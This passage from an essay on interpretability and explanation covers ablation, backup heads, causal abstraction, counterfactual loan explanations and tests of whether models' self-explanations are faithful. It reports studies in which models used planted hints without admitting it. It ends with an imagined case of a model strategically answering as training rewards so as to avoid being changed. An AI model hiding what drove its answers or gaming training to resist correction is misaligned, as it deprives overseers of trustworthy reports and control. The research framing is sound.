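*y* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂),

which gives the original outputs for all four inputs. If training had produced this network instead, the input (1, 0) would still have given 2. So *h*₁ was necessary to this network's output, although a network without it could have done just as well.

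In practice it is also hard to change one thing a model has learned and nothing else. Ravfogel and colleagues used an existing editing technique to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in a language model, then asked how 75 sentences about the museum would have read if the edited model had written them with the same sampling noise. About 55% of the new sentences placed the Louvre in Rome, and 45% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too, and in one case the museum's founding moved from 1308 under Bernard le Gendre to 1108 under Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes come from either side effects of the edit or associations the model had already learned. In the second case, some of the changes may belong to the counterfactual, since a museum in Rome probably would have had a different founder.

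### Who can find out what

Developers have the weights and the training data, and they can save the random draws. Outside researchers may have the weights of an openly published model but seldom all of its training data. Ordinary users can usually only send text and read the replies. The table shows weak access, meaning what each group could find out. Strong access is much rarer, even for developers, because nobody can know the results of more than a tiny fraction of the possible patches. A network with only 1,000 activations has about 10³⁰¹ sets of activations to patch.

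| What would have happened with… | Developers | Outside researchers with weights | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| a different prompt and a fresh draw | Yes, including exact probabilities | Yes, including exact probabilities | Yes, but often only by sampling replies many times |
| a changed activation | Yes | Yes | No |
| a different prompt and the same draw | Yes, if they saved the draw and know the sampler | Yes for text they generated; otherwise only a range of possible texts | Usually no |
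| a different action by an agent in the outside world | Only an estimate, usually from a simulator | Only an estimate, usually from a simulator | Rarely |
| different training data | By retraining, at great cost, or by estimate | Only with the data and training code, and mostly for small models | No |
| a missing concept | Only after choosing what "missing" means | Yes for deleting it from the finished network; seldom for retraining without it | No |

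## What if several explanations pass the same tests?

Someone who has a network's weights can compute the result of any patch, but in some networks the most obvious patches miss the cause. Consider a unit that fires if either of two inputs is on. Let *a* and *b* each be 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off, and let the unit's output be

*y* = min(1, *a* + *b*).

Suppose both inputs are on, so *y* = 1. To find out why, a researcher might switch off parts of the network and see what changes, a method called ablation.

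- With *a* off, *y* = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1.
- With *b* off, *y* = min(1, 1 + 0) = 1.
- With both off, *y* = min(1, 0 + 0) = 0.

A researcher who tried only the first two ablations would find no cause. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination. It is like both assassins firing at once, whereas in preemption the backup doesn't fire. Woodward's treatment of preemption also works here, because *a* makes a difference when *b* is held at 0, but the researcher has to think of holding *b* at 0.

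*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar unit to show that several explanations can pass a standard test. The network copies one input, *x*, to both *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by a circuit, a part of the network that they think produces it. To test a circuit, they can set everything outside it to 0 and check whether the output stays the same.

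| Proposed circuit | Output when *x* = 0 | Output when *x* = 1 | Matches the full network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *a* only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *b* only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

Three circuits pass the tests, and two of them tie for smallest. Swapping *a* and *b* would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats *a* and *b* alike can choose between those two circuits. The explanation is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions don't determine it uniquely.

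### Networks that compensate for lost parts

Language models contain this kind of redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer, which moves information between words, caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so might cause backups to form.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known case in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a text in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads, the components that make up attention layers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this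 margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from a part that does nothing. A small invented network shows how. Its input *x* is 0 or 1, and

*a* = *x*
*b* = max(0, *x* − *a*)
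*n* = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *a* + *b* + *n*.

In the intact network, *b* and *n* are always 0. Removing either one changes nothing, and raising either one slightly has the same effect on *y*. But if someone removes *a* when *x* is 1, *b* becomes 1 and keeps the output at 1, while *n* stays at 0. Of these tests, only the last shows that *b* is a backup and *n* is idle.

Their method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Finding the backups this reliably required removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

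*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts, which it calls counterweights, are active all along and push against the main signal. When an ablation removes the signal, this opposition disappears too, so the output falls by less than expected even without a backup that switches on.

One ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the part will contribute more to the right answer when the main signal is removed. Their predictions differ at intermediate signal strengths. Suppose a part contributes −2 when the signal is at full strength and 0 when it is absent. At half strength, a counterweight would contribute −1 because it responds in proportion to the signal, while a part that switches on only when the signal has nearly gone would still contribute −2.

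Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. Let *λ* be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal that belongs to the opposite answer. A part's contribution to the right answer was then roughly

*E* = *k* + *γλ*,

where *k* and *γ* are constants for that part, and a negative *γ* marks a counterweight. Of 81 parts, 68 had a *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these parts, although other smooth curves might fit equally well. Ahmad and colleagues had picked the 81 parts because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

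The two processes can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from a model with 410 million weights. Backup heads then contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a very small network, but not of a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

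They first tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or". They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

So many interpretations pass partly because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If everything above 0.5 counts as 1, the unit computes "or". If only values above 1.5 count as 1, it computes "and". An interpretation passes the test as long as each gate is consistent with the gates that feed into it.

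Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for parts that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, researchers give a step of the algorithm the value it would have for another input, patch the corresponding part of the network in the same way, and check whether the two outputs agree. An algorithm that passes such tests is called a causal abstraction of the network. The team tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

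Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

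These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that can each produce the behaviour by themselves can both belong to the true account, as *a* and *b* do. The different interpretations of one circuit are harder to reconcile, because they describe different steps between the same input and output.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to a group of units in a fairly simple way. Allowing more complicated matches makes the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if matches can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that each layer has some activations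 that would lead to each possible output.

Roughly, the first assumption means that the input can always be recovered from the activations. A complicated enough mapping can use the input to work out what the algorithm would output after a patch, and the second assumption ensures that some activations produce that output. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm's computation. In the same way, a codebook could turn any page of random letters into a scene from *Hamlet*, because the codebook itself would supply the scene.

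The theorem covers only networks that can perform the task, but in experiments the problem also arose in networks that can't do it at all. Sutter and colleagues gave the task with two names to untrained models from Pythia, a family of openly published language models. The algorithm they tested checks whether the names appear in the same order the second time and picks a name accordingly. With a flexible mapping, the untrained models' outputs matched the algorithm's predictions after 100% of the test patches.

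Two further results make this less alarming. The match was poor when the test sentences contained only names that had not been used to fit the mapping, so checking a mapping on new cases can expose some of these false successes. Linear mappings, which just rotate the activations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may add something the model lacks.

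### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about linear methods. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching along a single direction among the activations can change the output for the wrong reason. They used a toy network with three activations:

*h*₁ = *x*
*h*₂ = 0
*h*₃ = *x*
*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output always equals the input, and *h*₃ seems to carry the signal. *h*₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. *h*₂ stays at 0 for every input, though changing it would change the output. A researcher could run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in activations from *x* = 5, but only along the direction that points equally towards *h*₁ and *h*₂. The sum of these two activations is 4 higher for *x* = 5, so the patch raises each of them by 2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and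 the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching *h*₃ would have given the same output, so the researcher might conclude that the direction they patched carries the signal.

They found a similar direction in one layer of GPT-2 small. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference.

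*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to *h*₃ in the toy network. Part of that direction also has no effect, because raising *h*₃ by 2 while lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. So the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered correct also fails the test. The reply concludes that these patches reveal facts about how networks represent information and should not be called illusions. It also points out that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a part can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three parts with an effect of that size would together change it.

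Wu and colleagues seem right that the test isn't decisive. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates in the toy network lets the suspicious direction take the role of *h*₃. Makelov and colleagues have a stronger case for GPT-2, where patching the whole layer did not push the model towards the wrong name. This suggests that the layer doesn't normally determine which name the model picks, although other parts of the model could have compensated and hidden its role.

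### Comparisons with random networks

A method that finds explanations in an untrained network may be finding something that has little to do with training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it. The score measures how well a language model can use that description to judge which words activate the feature.

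They did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and for copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. Both did much better than a control in which fresh random numbers replaced every word each time it appeared.

The features did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while most features in the random copies responded to just one word or a few. A description such as "active on the word 'bank'" can be accurate for a random network, since random calculations can preserve the differences between words. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, though Heap and colleagues give no reason to think the descriptions are false.

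*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis compared so many regions that some were bound to match by chance, and it did not correct for this.

The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. In 300 film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier that used the activations also did better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones. The correlations would probably not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The classifier's success is harder to attribute to chance, because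 a word like "awful" can detectably change the activations even if the network has learned nothing.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

This is the usual *p*-value, so a small value means that a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. If none of 100 random networks matches it, *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the common threshold of 0.05.

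*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three earlier kinds of finding:

- **Positive and negative reviews.** Classifiers using the trained BERT's activations beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than those using random versions of BERT. The gap did widen in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.
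- **Places on a map.** In a small Pythia model, the initial representations of place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the names passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond what its initial representations contained.

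These tests can eliminate an explanation that would fit almost any network of the same design, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network much better than they fit random networks. For example, "*a* only" and "*b* only" would both pass if random networks seldom computed the right output.

### Fewer candidates, more tests or several answers

The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. Underspecification, in which many models predict the same data equally well, mainly affects classifiers, sparse autoencoders and other methods that look for patterns in activations. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and patching.

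The suggested remedy for underspecification is to restrict the explanations that researchers may propose, for instance to small circuits or linear mappings. It makes sense to exclude very complicated mappings, because they can perform the algorithm's computation themselves, but it is harder to say where the limit should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is independent reason to think that the network represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask whether one should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

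More interventions are the better remedy for overdetermination. If we set *x* to 0 and then force *a* to 1 in the network that copies *x* to *a* and *b*, the output is 1. The "*b* only" circuit predicts 0 because it ignores *a*. Forcing *b* to 1 instead rules out "*a* only" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both parts. Further tests can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly.

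The difficulty is knowing which interventions to try. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of any size. Gong and colleagues avoided most of this search because they already knew which three heads to remove.

Researchers could also accept several explanations if each helps people to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues mention that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they make the same predictions about everything that anyone might want to do. But "*a* only" and "*b* only" make different predictions about what happens when *a* is deleted. An engineer who believed "*a* only" and deleted *a* to stop the unit firing would find that it still fired.

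### Unknown or hidden?

Woodward objected that Hempel's laws were hidden from the people who were supposed to understand events through them. Someone might say that a network's true explanation is hidden in the same way if it is one of several that have passed every test so far.

In the simplest cases, one more test would reveal the correct explanation. A researcher who has switched off *a* and *b* only separately doesn't yet know that the output depended on them, but she could quickly find out by switching off both at once. She therefore has weak access to the explanation. If she guesses it before running the test, her explanation is correct but not warranted.

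She may also have strong access to part of the answer while several explanations remain. The explanations "*a* only", "*b* only" and "*a* and *b*" all imply that the output would be 0 if both parts were off, and the test that eliminated "neither" already confirmed this. So she knows that the output depended on at least one of the two being on.

In a large network, researchers could be unable in practice to find out which explanation is true, even though each test is easy. At a billion tests per second, trying every group of heads in GPT-2 small would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. If a backup matters only when an unusual combination of heads is missing, researchers may never find it. But they don't need to find every backup to explain what an intact model did. Like the witness to the assassination, a researcher who doesn't know about a backup can be right about what caused the behaviour but wrong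 about how to stop it.

Some explanations may also predict the same result for every intervention, so that no possible test could separate them. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the two ways of choosing coordinates imply the same output for any values of the three activations. Someone who thinks that only one of them describes what the network is really doing has to accept that no one can discover which one, much as Hempel's laws were hidden from the man at the desk. An interventionist can deny that there is any such fact, since the two descriptions imply the same answer to every question about what the output depended on.

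## What can be explained from a model's inputs and outputs alone?

People affected by a neural network's decisions can rarely switch off parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Someone whose bank refuses her a loan knows what she wrote on the form and what the bank answered, but the bank may treat how it reached that answer as a trade secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the bank can still explain its decision to her. In their example, the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000.

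A counterfactual explanation gives the input values that led to a decision, along with other values that would have led to a different one with the other inputs unchanged. It is meant to help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones in future. The person receiving the explanation doesn't have to know how the model works.

### The nearest application that would have succeeded

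Many changes to a loan application could turn a refusal into an offer, so the bank needs a way to choose which one to mention. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let *x* be the actual inputs, *x*′ the altered ones, *f* the model's score and *y*′ the score the applicant needs. They search for the *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the needed score, and the second penalises moving far from the actual inputs. The number *λ* sets how much a miss matters. They solve the problem repeatedly, raising *λ* each time, until the score is close enough to *y*′. They measure distance by adding up the changes to each input *k*, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies:

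*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Half of the people in the data lie within one MAD of the median, so a change of £10,000 counts as small if incomes vary a lot.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and three points for every year in the applicant's current job, and lends to anyone with at least 51 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years has 30 + 6 = 36 points. Let the MADs be £10,000 and two years. She could reach 51 points in either of these ways:

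- With an income of £45,000, she would have 45 + 6 = 51 points. The distance is 15/10 = 1.5.
- With seven years in her job, she would have 30 + 21 = 51 points. The distance is 5/2 = 2.5.

No combination of changes to income and employment reaches the target at a distance below 1.5, because one MAD of income adds ten points and one MAD of employment adds only six. With *λ* = 0.01, the search would stop at £40,000, five points short of the target. With *λ* = 1, it would reach £44,950, which rounds to the answer in the original example.

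The advice depends on how we measure distance. If we squared each term before adding, the nearest successful application would have an income of about £41,000 and 3.3 years in the job. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute differences because the counterfactuals they produce tend to change only a few inputs and so are easier to explain.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, asking what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One measure produced impossible answers, including earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the weighted absolute distance, one student would have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, and would also have needed to be white. The explanations for both black students changed their race, which shows that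 the network's predictions for them depended on it. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show it was irrelevant, since each explanation describes only some of the things a decision depended on.

With images, nearly the same search can also find a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets a completely different label from the model. Such pictures seem to lie just outside the range of real photographs, much as patching can put a network into a state that no input produces. The counterfactual is true of the model, but the owner of the photograph learns very little from it.

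### A higher salary may mean a new job

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model of the world and treats the inputs as independent of each other. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people can't usually change one fact about their lives and leave the others alone. They discuss an applicant who needs a higher income or a longer time in her job. The invented lender shows how she could go wrong:

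- She takes a new job at £45,000. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she has only 45 points and the lender refuses her again.
- She stays for two more years and gets a rise to £39,000. She now has 39 + 12 = 51 points, so she gets the loan with £6,000 less than the explanation said she needed.

The explanation was correct about the model. If the form had said £45,000 and two years, the lender would have offered her the loan. But she probably took it to mean that she would get the loan if she found a better-paid job, and that counterfactual is false. Like the runner whose exercise makes her eat more, she needs to distinguish the direct effect of a higher salary from the total effect of changing jobs. She may not know that the lender counts her years in the job, because the explanation didn't mention them.

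Wachter and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. If the bank had typed £30,000 when the applicant earned £45,000, correcting the entry would change her recorded income and nothing else, so she would learn what she needed to know from the explanation. They also think building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be very hard. That seems right, but it supports using these explanations to contest decisions more than using them as advice.

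Barocas and colleagues found other assumptions that can fail. A lender whose applicants have similar incomes might have an income MAD of £5,000. The salary rise would then be 15/5 = 3 units away, while five more years in the job would still be 2.5. This lender would therefore advise the same applicant to stay in her job, although it scores her the same. A model might also favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone following the advice could overshoot. And lenders often retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time she has followed it. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders should treat the advice as a promise and honour it anyway.

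Lenders in the United States must already give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Official guidance suggests finding the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below average. If the average applicant earns £38,000 and has eight years in the job, our applicant is 8 points below average on income and 18 below on employment. Her principal reason would be her short employment, whereas her nearest counterfactual concerns her income. Both are correct, because the principal reason identifies what counted most against her and the counterfactual identifies what it would take to succeed. Barocas and colleagues worry that an explanation based on the easiest change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something a person can't change, such as race.

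*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons, and classifies nearly all existing methods as giving sufficient reasons for individual cases. An income of £45,000 would have been sufficient for the loan but not necessary, since a longer time in the job would also have worked.

### What the EU's Court of Justice decided

A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. She asked the company to explain the rating and took the matter to court. The company told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", but the information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the rating.

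European data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this should include the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned to her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this.

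The Court added that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court wrote only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

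One can deduce a customer's score from the scoring formula and her data, so together they come close to a DN explanation. The Court's reason for finding a formula alone inadequate resembles Woodward's objection to Hempel's hidden arguments. But the Court was interpreting a law about transparency, so its judgment doesn't settle what an explanation is. It also required an explanation of the principles actually applied, so the explanation has to be correct as well as intelligible.

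A single counterfactual may not be enough even under this ruling, because the Court held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. "You would have got the loan with £45,000" leaves out the applicant's time in her job, so a cautious lender would describe the effect of changing each input. The applicant would also have trouble checking the lender's counterfactual unless the lender let her submit altered applications and see the results.

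### Asking the model

Language models can explain their own decisions, so a user might ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the replies were true. They used three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could try every one. In one, a model used a person's age and education, which had 1,920 possible combinations, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease.

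The researchers first recorded the model's answer to every possible input. They then asked the model to alter each input so that it would have given the opposite answer. Finally, they used the recorded answers to check whether each alteration changed the prediction and whether a smaller one would have been enough.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet on the house price task its changes exceeded the minimum needed by an average of 42% of the full range of possible houses. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest possible house, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such counterfactuals are true but not very helpful, like telling a loan applicant that she would have succeeded with an income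 of £1 million.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of suggestions that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all tasks, models found the smallest successful change only 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for reasons why the suggestions failed. For one model, 91% of failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable answers were not the main reason. Another model, o3, made no errors in 1,000 tests of comparing distances, so poor arithmetic wasn't the main reason either. But in 30 samples of written reasoning, a model other than o3 never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as if some other system were making the prediction. Telling it to predict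 its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Any user could also avoid the problem by trying altered inputs in new conversations, as the researchers did. That gives the user weak access to the counterfactuals even when the model's account of them is false.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it matches how the model produced its answer. To test this, researchers can ask a question once as it is and once with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

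*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test and found that models often failed to acknowledge the hint even in their reasoning. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that models used planted hints but admitted it in only a minority of their reasoning traces. It compares this with experiments from the 1970s in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

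Later results depend on where one looks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 openly published models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| In its answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the visible answer did so in only about 33%. A user who sees only the answer would usually miss the model's mention of the hint in its reasoning.

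Results also depend on how responses are judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge counted 69.7% of a set of responses as faithful, and another method counted 82.6%. The two disagreed most about hints that appealed to a user's opinion, where their figures differed by 43 percentage points. Because the choice of method can change results this much, small differences between models in such tests mean little. Both March 2026 studies still found many cases in which a model did not mention a hint that had influenced it.

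The hint test establishes a cause, because the researchers vary the hint and keep the question the same. But it covers only causes that researchers have thought to plant. A model could mention every hint and still misdescribe how it reaches its answers when there are no hints. Hints also influence newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to study.

### Explanations that help people predict

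Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much a model's explanation helps others to predict its answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a second case that differed from the first in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. If *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it, the score is

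(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations were much more useful for predicting diabetes diagnoses (average score 0.43) than choices in moral dilemmas (0.06).

Some explanations made predictions worse, and between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. Under its stated principle it would have let the car continue again, so that principle can't have been the whole reason for its first choice.

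*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer to one question helped both people and language models predict its answer to a second. Without an explanation, predictors tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. But the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the second question.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without stating what caused them. A barometer helps people predict storms without causing them, and a false explanation can help in the same way. For example, a lender's model might look only at postcodes but explain its refusals by low income, when richer applicants mostly live in the postcodes it favours. Suppose we have ten pairs of real applicants, and the first applicant in each pair was refused. In eight pairs, the second applicant has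 a higher income and lives in a favoured postcode. In one pair only the income is higher, and in one only the postcode is better.

The model therefore changes its answer in nine of the ten pairs. Someone who expects it to repeat its answer predicts correctly once, while someone who relies on the explanation predicts correctly eight times. This gives the explanation a score of (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.78, about twice the best result of any model in the study. But the answer would never change if an applicant raised only the income on her form, so the explanation is wrong about why the answers change, even though it predicts them well for real applicants.

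Mayne, Kang and colleagues had a good reason to use real cases, since changing one fact at a time can produce patients who make no medical sense. Researchers who patch activations must also choose between realistic and unrealistic inputs. Realistic inputs show how a model normally behaves, but several possible causes may change together. Separating those causes may require inputs that nobody would normally submit.

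### Do models know something about themselves that others don't?

The same study tested whether models have information about their own decisions that other models lack. It replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictors did slightly worse with the replacements. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Across five families of models, the replacement explanations kept 88% to 95% of the benefit.

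Mayne, Kang and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching what they eat. But the difference could also arise if some tendency in a model affects both its explanations and its answers. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than an outsider's would, even if the model can't detect that tendency.

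Other tests have given conflicting results. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a different model with the same information did. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Further tests showed it was relying on clues in the text that anyone could have used.

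*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined several findings that seemed to show introspection. In one kind of study, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then show the model some examples and ask it to sort new ones. Success might suggest that the model can detect its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers using only the words of each sentence did at least as well. When the researchers chose groups that no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the models were only slightly more accurate than if they had always named the larger group.

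In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a pattern for a concept directly to a model's activations, and the model sometimes reported that something had interfered with it. These reports seemed harder to explain away, because nothing in the prompt could have revealed the interference. Singh and colleagues ran a version with four openly published models and added a case in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported interference in this case too, even after instructions that explained the difference. They may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its cause.

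Detecting a state is not enough to explain what it did. A model that learns to predict its own answers might do so by running much the same calculation in advance, as Singh and colleagues note. It could then predict its output on several other inputs and compare the results to find out which inputs mattered. But a correct prediction alone wouldn't show what inside the model had produced the answer.

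### A reason the model seemed to reject

A model's written reasons need testing, as an imagined case shows. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but expects training to reward another. It writes that giving the second answer would stop training from making it less honest. It then appears to dismiss this thought, but gives the second answer anyway.

The reasoning supports two incompatible explanations. The thought may have influenced the answer even though the model appeared to dismiss it, or the model may have rejected the thought and given the expected answer for some other reason. Reading the text more closely won't show which is correct.

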